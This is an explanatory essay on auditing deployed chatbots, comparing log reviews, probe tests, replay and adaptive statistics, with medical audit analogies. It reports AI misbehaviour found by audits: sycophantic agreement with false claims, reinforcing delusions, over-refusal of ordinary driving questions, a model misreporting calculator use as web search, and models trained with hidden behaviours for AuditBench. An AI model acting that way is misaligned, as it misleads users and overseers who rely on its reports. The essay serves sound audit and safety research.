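An audit published in the journal BMJ Open in April 2026 rated half of chatbots' answers to health questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, a figure that has been widely repeated without its conditions. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly steer a layperson towards an ineffective treatment, or towards harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

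By that standard, 124 of the 250 answers were problematic, and 49 of those were highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They refused to answer only two questions.

In early 2025, five popular chatbots often gave poor answers to medical questions that researchers had worded to push them towards misinformation. The researchers also picked subjects already full of misinformation, and they acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem. CIDRAP's headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, leaves out how the questions were chosen. The audit doesn't show that half of all medical answers were poor, even at that time.

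More than a year passed between the test and its publication, and by then OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 and later models. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), by contrast, questioned four chatbots about a foreskin condition on 1 July 2026 and published the results in October, in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*. They also recorded the versions that the products displayed, such as GPT-5.5 for ChatGPT and 3.5 Flash for Gemini, which lets readers see when the results are out of date.

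Auditors can also repeat an old test on newer models. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* describes a November 2025 test that reused 90 prompts from 2023. The prompts were meant to elicit false health claims, such as that sunscreen causes cancer. Between the two tests, ChatGPT had gone from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1, and Claude from Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the prompts were the same, a change in the results can't be due to harder or easier questions, though developers may have trained the newer models on published prompts.

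Pressure can also come in a follow-up message. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek with more than 40,000 questions about films and novels. Each model wrote true and false statements about a work, judged them, and then answered again after a nudge from the user. In one such nudge, the researchers asked about a scene with a Hitler reference, whether or not the film had one. Agreement with the false claim rose by 28 per cent when they pressed the models on it. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time under subtle prompting, while Claude resisted them best.

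The method needs no human-written answer key, so it takes little work to repeat. But a false claim about a film is easy to concede, and a chatbot that wrongly agrees that Hitler had a cameo might still reject a false claim about a refund policy. RIT's account doesn't name the model versions.

### Simulated patients and an insurer's handbook

Single questions are a poor test of mental-health conversations because a chatbot may reinforce a delusion only after several sympathetic replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore used Petri to simulate 30 kinds of vulnerable user. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a distorted belief or help with a risky plan.

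Each simulated user talked to each of nine models three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was instructed to provoke a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from 1, for no concerning behaviour, to 10, for clearly harmful behaviour. The nine models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B.

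Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except for Grok. The models gave concerning replies most often to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and far less often to psychologically healthy ones.

Scores also got worse as conversations went on. To find out whether an early reply affected later ones, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next replies were less concerning than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later.

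"Clinically validated" here means that the study compared the model judge's ratings with clinicians' ratings. Twenty-seven clinicians rated individual exchanges, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which supports using the judge but raises doubts about clinicians' ratings as a standard. Agreement was better on whole conversations, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the psychiatrist who rated those was the study's lead author.

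Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in an audit that Claude both ran and graded, so the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, where lower is better. They argue that this rules out favouritism because 1.9 is still below GPT-5's 3.02. The comparison doesn't establish that, since GPT-5's score came from the audit that Claude ran, and a stricter auditor might have raised every model's score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably was the best, because when a judge from each company rated the same conversations, their scores had a correlation of 0.91. Confirming it would have required GPT-5 to audit the other eight models too.

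Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, so their results apply more to the models than to ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them. The simulated users were also trying to make the models fail, so the scores can't show how many real patients get a harmful reply. When the audit came out in August 2026, ChatGPT had offered GPT-5.5 for at least a month.

Probe audits of ordinary companies' chatbots are rarely published. One exception is *Public Road Safety Chatbot*, a case study from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, though it doesn't name the company. The testing firm Verify AI examined a multinational insurer's public chatbot, which gives driving advice based on a handbook of about 200 pages. The firm asked 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 road safety questions that went beyond the handbook, and 50,000 questions designed to make the chatbot break its rules.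 The chatbot answers at most ten questions in a row, so the test must have taken at least 16,000 conversations.

Language models wrote many of the questions and graded nearly all the answers, and people checked the grading. The testers found that the chatbot often made things up and refused many reasonable questions about safe driving. In the basic test, many of the apparent errors were refusals, which the insurer would need to fix differently from wrong advice.

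The testers saw only the chatbot's final answers, not which model it used or which passages it had retrieved, so they couldn't easily tell why it had gone wrong. They also worked on a test copy, and the live chatbot may have behaved differently. But the exercise took about 46 hours of staff time and less than £1,000 in fees for commercial models, which many companies could afford.

The case study doesn't give a failure rate. The testers must have had a precise one after 160,000 questions, but a reader can't tell whether the chatbot invented facts in 2 per cent of its answers or 40 per cent.

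### Which results reach the public

Whoever runs an audit usually also decides whether to publish it, and both operators and outside auditors have reasons to be selective. An operator that finds an embarrassing failure rate in its logs can fix the problem without disclosing it. OpenAI and Anthropic described their faults in detail, but by then many users had noticed the problems. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Nobody outside these companies knows how many faults they caught before any customer complained, so the published cases may make internal checks look worse than they are.

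Published log audits are very scarce, at least in medicine. Lange and colleagues screened about 3,700 database records, some possibly duplicates, and found no earlier study that monitored the safety of a public, unsupervised chatbot for patients by reading its conversations. The closest comparisons were services in which doctors supervised the AI. Hospitals and companies may well run such audits without publishing them.

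Outsiders have the opposite incentive, because a newsroom that asks a city chatbot 20 questions and gets 20 correct answers has no story. Suppose 40 groups each ask 20 questions of chatbots that are wrong 5 per cent of the time. About 14 groups will find no errors, and about three will find three or more. If only those three publish, their average failure rate will be about 16 per cent, more than three times the true rate, even though all three did their work honestly.

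The choice of questions adds to this, because outsiders understandably ask about topics where they expect problems. Real users started the conversations with jAImes, Lange and colleagues' chatbot, and a model rated most of them. In the BMJ Open audit, experts rated five chatbots' answers to questions written to provoke misinformation. The two sets of results would probably have looked very different even if the same chatbot had produced both. Lange and colleagues call the contrast instructive and describe jAImes as a deliberate alternative to general-purpose chatbots, but to learn whether it is safer, someone would have to ask it the BMJ Open questions and have the same experts rate the answers.

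The size of the selection effect is hard to measure because unpublished audits are hard to count. Comparing several chatbots in one audit reduces the effect, since good results then appear alongside bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score might never have reached a journal if it had been the only model in the mental-health audit. Auditors can also publicly register the chatbot, the questions and the pass mark before starting, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Other people can then see that the test was planned, even if the chatbot passes or the auditor never reports the result.

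## How many failures each method misses

Even an operator that published every audit in full could list only the failures it had found. If a log audit reports twelve faults in the airline's chatbot, there may be twelve or there may be sixty, and the report would look the same. To measure what an audit misses, someone has to know about failures from another source. They can check the same conversations again by a more reliable method, or they can plant faults and count how many the audit reports. (The overlap between two audits' findings also allows a rough estimate.)

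### Doctors, actors and medical records

The closest direct comparison comes from medicine. A standardized patient is an actor who presents the same illness in the same way to every doctor. The actor arrives unannounced and, after the appointment, marks on a checklist what the doctor did. A reviewer can use the same checklist to judge the visit from the medical record. The visit resembles a probe and the record review resembles a log audit, except that the doctor writes the record.

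*How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) reported on 160 visits to 20 doctors at two US Veterans Affairs medical centres by actors posing as patients with diabetes, coronary artery disease, chronic lung disease or low back pain. The doctors did 68 per cent of what they should have done according to the actors' checklists, but only 54 per cent according to the medical records. Measured against the checklists, the records had a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 81 per cent for necessary care.

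Those two figures describe how well the record captures care that the doctor gave. An auditor wants to find the care that the doctor left out, which swaps them. For every 100 necessary actions, the results work out roughly like this:

| | Doctor did it | Doctor left it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the record | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Not in the record | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

A reviewer with only the record would report 46 omissions, but in 20 of those cases (43%) the doctor had done the right thing without writing it down. The reviewer would also miss six of the 32 real omissions (19%), because the record contained something that the actor didn't see happen.

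Record review did worse on unnecessary care, such as an antibiotic for a viral infection. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009), a review of 15 reports, states that the records of the same visits contained 65 per cent of the unnecessary actions that the actors reported. A reviewer using only the records would have missed about a third.

In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), Peabody and colleagues added a third method by having the doctors also answer written cases that matched the actors' cases exactly. The average scores were 76.2 per cent from the actors, 71.0 from the written cases and 65.6 from the records, so the written cases, an open test, came closer to the actors' result than the records did. Hrisos and colleagues count both papers as reports of a single study, so one doesn't independently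 confirm the other.

*Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (Luck and Peabody, 2002) compared actors' checklists with transcripts from hidden recorders they carried on 40 visits. The two agreed on 91 per cent of 1,258 items. The actors' sensitivity was 95 per cent and their specificity 85 per cent. Most of their mistakes favoured the doctor, as expected, because they had been told to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt. If the actors in the 2000 study were equally accurate, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the doctors' score only from 68 to 66 per cent, still well above the 54 per cent in the records.

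(The doctors said they had spotted the actor in 27 of those 40 visits. That makes the visits less typical, but the checklist and the recording describe the same visit either way.)

Later studies had similar results. UCSF (2004) describes another study led by Peabody, in which records were wrong about the doctor's diagnosis 43 per cent of the time. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 105 notes by 36 doctors with actors' hidden recordings. They found that some notes listed services the doctor hadn't provided, and concluded that nobody should assume the record reflects the care delivered. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with recordings of 49 Veterans Affairs visits. 31 of the 49 notes matched the transcript on problems the patient raised, and only 21 matched on problems the clinician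 raised.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that a record is accurate. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, a study of nine emergency doctors, independent raters agreed 98.2 per cent of the time on what the records contained about patients' symptoms. They would have agreed just as well about a recorded symptom that the doctor had never asked about.

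Sensitivity also varies widely between kinds of care, which an overall figure like 70 per cent doesn't show. In the biggest study that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, covering more than 4,400 visits, the record's sensitivity ranged from 8 per cent for advice on diet to 92 per cent for laboratory tests. In another study, it was 83 per cent for taking blood pressure but only about 30 per cent for advice on smoking or alcohol. Doctors evidently recorded tests far more reliably than conversations. Hrisos and colleagues therefore advise against pooling different actions into one sensitivity figure, which is what Luck and colleagues had done.

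### What carries over to a chatbot

The largest error in the medical table mostly doesn't apply to chatbot logs. Twenty of every 100 necessary medical actions happened but were missing from the record, whereas a chatbot's log should contain every word the customer saw. The medical figures therefore don't show that a log audit of a chatbot misses a fifth of failures, or that two-fifths of its findings are false.

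Logged conversations can contain false records of what the system did. A chatbot can write "I've cancelled your return flight" without calling the booking system, much as a doctor can note an examination that didn't take place. An auditor would have to check the logged tool calls to find that nothing had been cancelled.

Missing context is almost the same problem in AI audits as in medical ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Uncharted territory* (2012), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes an analysis of doctors who failed to adapt treatment to patients' circumstances, such as their access to care or social support. These failures led to substantial extra costs, often from unnecessary medicines. An actor posing as a patient knows those circumstances from the script, but someone who reads the record later may not realize that the doctor should have asked about them.

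The same thing could happen at the airline. A customer who asks for a refund after travelling may not mention that the airline had cancelled her original flight home. The chatbot's reply, "We don't give refunds after travel", looks correct in the log. If a test customer has the cancellation in her script and would mention it if asked, the auditor can see that the chatbot never asked.

The study that compared checklists with full transcripts is the closest to a chatbot audit. An airline can copy it cheaply by taking 100 probe conversations that people have confirmed as failures and adding them, unmarked, to the log that its checker reads. If the checker flags 70, it probably catches between 60 and 78 per cent of such failures. But failures in real customers' conversations may be harder to recognise than those in the probes.

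None of these comparisons counts failures in conversations that nobody sampled or on questions that nobody asked, which are a large part of what an audit can miss. The medical reviewers received the records of exactly the visits the actors had made, so the sensitivity figures measure only how well someone judges a case they are given.

Two methods can have similar average scores but find different failures. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* tested clinicians in seven Chinese provinces with unannounced actors and, at least a week later, with a simulated patient on a computer. The researchers could match scores for only 146 of the 720 visits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two methods was 0.37 for taking the patient's history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. A clinician's score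 with the simulated patient was a poor guide to what the same clinician did with an apparently real one. Any comparison of audits should match their results failure by failure.

### Planted faults in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used their AuditBench models to measure how often an automated auditor finds a planted fault. The models contain 14 hidden behaviours, each implanted by four different training recipes. One model flatters every user, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

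The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, the agent questioned the model at length without knowing what to look for, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
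|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Giving the model raw text to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% |

With chat alone, the agent missed the planted behaviour in nearly two-thirds of runs. The two best tools in the table depended on a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat. Someone typing into an airline's chat window can't use those tools or rewrite the model's standing instructions, which even the chat-only agent could do.

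The averages hide large differences between behaviours. The chat-only agent found one model family's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it found the scepticism in only one of 16. If every behaviour had a 35.5 per cent chance of being found in each run, seven independent runs would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a given behaviour at least once. At one in 16, it would take 47 runs. An airline can't make up for a weak set of probes by running it a few more times, because the runs will tend to miss the same faults.

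Agents missed some behaviors even after seeing the evidence. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. They noticed a model's deference to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without summaries, but noticed a model's concern for animals in 37, compared with 60.

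It is hard to say whether 35.5 per cent understates or overstates how well an ordinary probe audit would do. An airline's auditor has a written policy to test against, so doesn't have to guess what kind of fault to look for, and a current frontier model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. On the other hand, ten guesses per run is generous, and wrong guesses don't lower the score. An airline that received such a list would have to investigate all ten. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrowly trained faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

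### An agent that looks for misleading websites

AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, March 2026) measures both on real websites. The study tested an agent built on GPT-5 that looks for dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or obstruct the user. The agent visited the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and went through the steps Californians follow to ask to see the data held on them, stopping before it submitted the request.

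These faults were already on the sites. People labelled eight kinds of dark pattern on 100 of the sites, and the researchers compared the agent's findings with those labels. With its best instructions, the agent found 74.4 per cent of the patterns, and 88.0 per cent of its reports were correct. The results for five of the eight kinds show where it had trouble.

| Kind of dark pattern | Share the agent found | Share of its reports that were correct |
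|---|---|---|
| A distracting element competes with the one the user needs | 100% | 84.0% |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Instructions split across many pages | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Instructions that contradict each other | 71.0% | 95.7% |
| Hidden information | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The agent was good at spotting things on the page it was viewing but poor at noticing when something was missing or out of sight. A chatbot auditor is likely to have the same trouble noticing when an answer leaves out the refund deadline.

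Missing so many cases also makes the count too low. When Sun and colleagues ran the agent on the other 356 sites, it reported hidden information on 21.1 per cent of those where it completed the process. If its precision (0.85) and recall (0.405) were the same there as on the labelled sites, the real share was about 44 per cent (21.1 × 0.85/0.405).

Telling the agent to act as an auditor raised the share of patterns it found from 60 to 73 per cent, but only half of its reports were then correct, down from 61 per cent. Adding worked examples raised the share of correct reports to 80 per cent, but the agent did not find noticeably more patterns. The researchers took some of the examples from the 100 test sites, so the final figures may overstate how well the agent performs.

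The figures also exclude sites where the agent didn't finish. It completed the process on 87 per cent of the labelled sites and 79 per cent of the others, although its software reported 95 and 89 per cent. If dark patterns were equally common on the unfinished sites, the agent found about 65 per cent of the patterns on all 100 labelled sites. The true figure could be lower, because some sites may have stopped the agent by hiding the form. An auditor of chatbots should likewise have a person retry every probe that stalls, since the stall may itself be a failure by the chatbot.

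Some of the agent's "misses" may be reasonable disagreements, because the labels were also open to dispute. Two people independently labelled the first 20 sites, with a kappa of only 0.52. After they discussed their differences, kappa rose to 0.74 on the next 20, and one of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone.

### A direct comparison on one chatbot

None of these studies ran a log audit and a probe audit on the same deployed chatbot. OpenAI published figures from live traffic and from test conversations for the same GPT-5 update, but those figures compare rates of poor replies and don't show which failures each method missed. An airline could find out by planting faults in its chatbot and recording which ones each method misses.

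People outside both audit teams would write 100 faults, each making a private copy of the chatbot give a particular kind of wrong answer. About half should break a written rule, such as the one on refunds after travel. The rest should be faults that no rule covers, such as adding a bag to a stranger's booking. A single copy with all 100 faults would be far too broken, so the airline would spread them over ten copies and add two without faults to count false alarms.

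The log team needs realistic records, but no real customer should receive a planted wrong answer. The airline can take stored chats, with personal details removed, and find those in which a customer's question triggers a fault. The altered copy then writes the reply to that question, and the chat ends there. Some of the other chats have to end early too, so that an abrupt ending doesn't reveal a planted answer. This method keeps the customers' own words and leaves each question as common as it is in real traffic. At 10,000 chats per copy, the experiment would use a little over a month of logs.

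The probe team would get the airline's policies and a chat window for each copy. Both teams would have the same number of working hours, and neither would know how many faults there were. Different people should audit different copies, because comparing one log auditor with one probe auditor would mostly measure which of them is the better auditor. A panel that doesn't know which team sent each report would then match the reports to the planted faults, and separately count any real faults that nobody planted.

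The main measure is the share of planted faults that each method reports. Faults that both methods find, or both miss, don't show which is better, so the number of faults needed depends on how often the two disagree. The table gives this number for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, assuming the two methods' misses are unrelated.

| Log audit finds | Probe audit finds | Faults needed |
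|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 45 |
| 50% | 70% | 96 |
| 60% | 70% | 359 |

The percentages are guesses, and the calculation would give the same numbers if the log audit were the better method. A hundred faults would also be enough to estimate each method's success rate to within about ten percentage points. However, results from the same copy will tend to be similar because the same people audited it. With ten faults per copy, even a weak correlation of 0.05 would raise the number of faults needed from 96 to about 140. Rankin and colleagues warn that it is often hard to get a large enough sample for a secret shopper study, and that there is no settled way to allow for this kind of variation when planning one.

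The result will depend heavily on how common the airline's planted faults are. Suppose the log team reads a random 1,000 of each copy's 10,000 chats. If a fault appears in 100 of the chats, the team is almost certain to read at least one of them. The chance falls to about 65 per cent if the fault appears in ten chats, and to 10 per cent if it appears in one. How often customers ask the question that triggers a fault doesn't directly affect the probe team's chances of finding it. The airline should therefore report results separately for common and rare faults, because the mix could determine which method gets the better overall score.

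## Using logs and probes together

An experiment that compares log audits with probe audits has to keep the two teams apart. In everyday work, though, the airline should have them work together, because each team can use the other's findings to decide where to look next.

### The working loop

Suppose a reviewer finds a logged chat in which an airline's chatbot wrongly invites a customer to claim a refund after travel. The probe team removes the personal details, creates a matching test booking and writes the ideal answer from the current policy. It then runs the probe several times, because one logged failure doesn't show how often the fault occurs. If the chatbot gets this question wrong 5 per cent of the time, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will all be correct. The airline should therefore keep the probe in its nightly set even if the chatbot passes at first. The probe should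 also stay after the repair, since a later change to the model or its instructions can bring the fault back.

After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's use inside the company and turned the failures it had observed into tests. It reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. The company also rebuilt its monitoring, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement.

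The most useful logged failures are the ones that no rule covers, which are also the hardest to find. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, in these conversations. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained that the data had gone. A probe that ended with ChatGPT's first reply could easily have missed it.

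However, conversations in which the user's mood worsens are only twice as likely as others to contain a violation. If mood worsens in 5 per cent of conversations, those conversations contain only about a tenth of the violations. Reviewing them is a good way to find new kinds of failure, but as with other triggers, it can't replace reviewing a random sample.

A failed probe should also start a search of past logs. If a probe finds the refund fault first, the airline knows that the chatbot can mislead customers, but not how many it has misled or who they are. The record of model and prompt versions may show when the fault began. If it began three months ago, about 450 customers have had a wrong answer. A checker with 90 per cent sensitivity would find about 405 of them and miss about 45. If the airline wants to put things right for every affected customer, that is a lot to miss, and it may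 be worth having people read all 1,500 chats about refunds after travel, which would take 50 hours at two minutes each.

Finally, the auditor can use the logs to decide where the airline needs new probes. The auditor lists the subjects in the policy and counts how many sampled conversations cover each one. By the rule of three, 30 acceptable answers with no failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10 per cent, so a subject with fewer than 30 conversations is a good candidate for probes. Subjects with no conversations, such as a fare rule that doesn't take effect until Monday, should come first.

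### Replaying real conversations

When the airline replaces its chatbot's model, last month's logged answers no longer show how the chatbot behaves, but the auditor can use the customers' questions to test the new model. In this method, called replay, the auditor takes a real conversation up to one of the customer's messages, the new model writes the next reply, and a checker grades it. Auditors usually run replay before the new model's release, and a log audit afterwards can test whether replay correctly predicted the model's behavior.

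Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used it to forecast how often new versions of GPT-5 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about their use of tools or producing hateful content. After each release, the same automated graders measured the rates in real traffic.

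The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. Among the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble in the past, did so in seven. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where the old and new models both had a failure rate of zero on the chosen prompts, so the tests couldn't indicate a direction.

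Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, replay did better in eight. But nobody knows before a release which categories those will be, so this doesn't help an operator decide which forecasts to trust.

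The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Calculator hacking was also replay's best discovery. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the replayed conversations would have uncovered it before release. This is only limited evidence that replay finds new problems, because they made the check in hindsight and it concerns one fairly common fault.

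The team registered its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, it improved the method and registered a second set without having looked at the results. After seeing them, it corrected two errors in the comparison figures. Replay gave better rate estimates than the hard prompts in eight of nine categories in the second set as registered, and in six after the corrections.

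Most of the biggest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, and changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy, but that is difficult when the model uses tools. When the airline's new model looks up a booking, replay can return the result stored in the log. If the new model checks something the old one never checked, such as whether the airline cancelled the original flight, the log may not contain the result. The auditor also can't let a replayed conversation issue a real refund.

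OpenAI had another model imitate the tools and tested this on records of employees using a coding agent. The imitating model received the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

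Another advantage of replay over invented tests is that the conversations give a model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

Outsiders can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations, but most of them would be useless for auditing an airline's chatbot.

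Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how a customer would respond to the new model's answer. Lim and Neo's continuation audits allow several more exchanges, but the auditor steers them towards a chosen behaviour, so they are unsuitable for estimating an ordinary failure rate. OpenAI warns that its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Replay is also limited to questions that customers have already asked.

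### Where the logs are thin

Probes can fill those gaps. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) shows how to divide a limited number of probes among the gaps to estimate an agent's average performance. In the paper's setting, the auditor also has a fixed set of logs from an older system or from human operators.

For a chatbot, let t(x) be the share of future conversations on subject x, b(x) the share of logged conversations on it, and m(x) the share of probes. If probes make up a fraction α of all the data, the combined share is:

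q(x) = (1 − α) × b(x) + α × m(x)

The mismatch between the combined data and future conversations is:

Ψ = Σ t(x)² / q(x)

Ψ equals the chi-squared divergence, Σ (t(x) − q(x))² / q(x), plus one. (Expanding the square gives Ψ − 2 + 1, because the shares in t and in q each add up to one.) Ψ is therefore 1 when the data match future use exactly, and higher otherwise. With n conversations, and under some conditions on how well the auditor can estimate the shares, the mean squared error of the final estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n.

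Suppose the airline is about to start flights to a new country and expects 10 per cent of future questions to be about visas. Only one of its 1,000 logged chats mentions a visa, and the airline has time for 100 more checks.

| What the 100 extra checks are | Visa chats in the combined data | Ψ | Equivalent number of perfectly matched chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chats from the same log | 0.1% | 10.8 | about 100 |
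| Probes in the expected mix of subjects | 1% | 1.8 | about 600 |
| Probes about visas only | 9.2% | 1.0 | about 1,100 |

The last column shows the 1,100 chats divided by Ψ. Using all the probes on visas works best because the log already has plenty of chats on the other topics.

If no logged chat mentions visas, the visa term in Ψ divides by zero and the mismatch is infinite. Collecting ten times as many chats from the same customers doesn't help when none of them has a reason to ask, because the share of visa chats stays at zero. Adding a few probes about visas makes the mismatch finite.

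The full method is more complicated because an auditor often can't test the situation of interest directly. For instance, to see what a chatbot does after a customer rejects a voucher, the auditor first has to get the chatbot to offer one. Li and colleagues therefore choose only among probes that the environment allows. They work in three rounds, using each round's results to re-estimate which situations the agent will meet and which are still missing from the data.

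They tested the method on a small grid with a wall to walk around, a simulated moon lander, and a driving simulator that uses recorded traffic from the self-driving company Waymo. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error in the estimated score. The scores have different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Logs only | Logs plus partly random probes | Logs plus runs of the audited agent | Logs plus designed probes |
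|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Moon lander | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

In the grid task, the random probes were fully random. The true score there was about 3.0, so an estimate from the logs alone was nearly useless, but five designed probes reduced the typical error to about a tenth of the score. The advantage of designed probes over simply running the audited agent shrank as the number of probes grew. In the last row, running the agent did slightly better, though the gap could be chance. Designed probes had the lowest error in the other six driving settings.

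None of these experiments involved conversation. In the designed probes, the auditor chose how to steer the car or lander instead of leaving it to the audited agent, then recorded the scores and reweighted them to estimate how the agent would have done. An airline's auditor, by contrast, controls only the customer's questions, and the chatbot produces its own replies. So the rule for dividing probes among subjects carries over to chatbots more easily than the rest of the method. The method also works only if the chatbot responds to a probe as it would to a customer's question. Otherwise the combined data mix two different failure rates.

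### Choosing each test after seeing the last

A good auditor follows up suspicious answers, so an odd answer about a refund will probably lead to another question about refunds. Ordinary statistics become unreliable when the auditor does this or checks the log repeatedly, because they assume that the auditor fixed the questions and their number in advance.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by comparing two competing claims. The first is that the system has no weak spot, meaning it meets a minimum standard in every group of cases above a certain size. The second is that the auditor's search will find a weak spot within a set number of tests and then keep testing it.

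The auditor tests the first claim by, in effect, betting against the system. Suppose the airline claims that its chatbot is right at least 95 per cent of the time on every subject that makes up at least half a per cent of traffic. The auditor can use the running score from the monthly log checks, which starts at 1, triples after a wrong answer and falls by about a tenth after a right one. Unlike in those checks, the auditor may change subject before every question.

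Suppose the auditor asks five questions about baggage and gets five right answers, which lower the score to 0.57. The auditor then switches to refunds, where the answers are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The score reaches 41.6, past the threshold of 20, so the auditor can reject the airline's claim after ten questions. If the claim were true, no way of choosing subjects would make the score grow on average, so the 5 per cent limit on false alarms still holds.

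The auditor can choose any subject but has to draw the question at random from those customers ask about it. Picking only the hardest refund question, for example, would make the chatbot look worse on refunds than it is. The result shows only that at least one subject falls below 95 per cent. It doesn't give the failure rate on that subject or the chatbot's average, because the auditor deliberately looked for failures.

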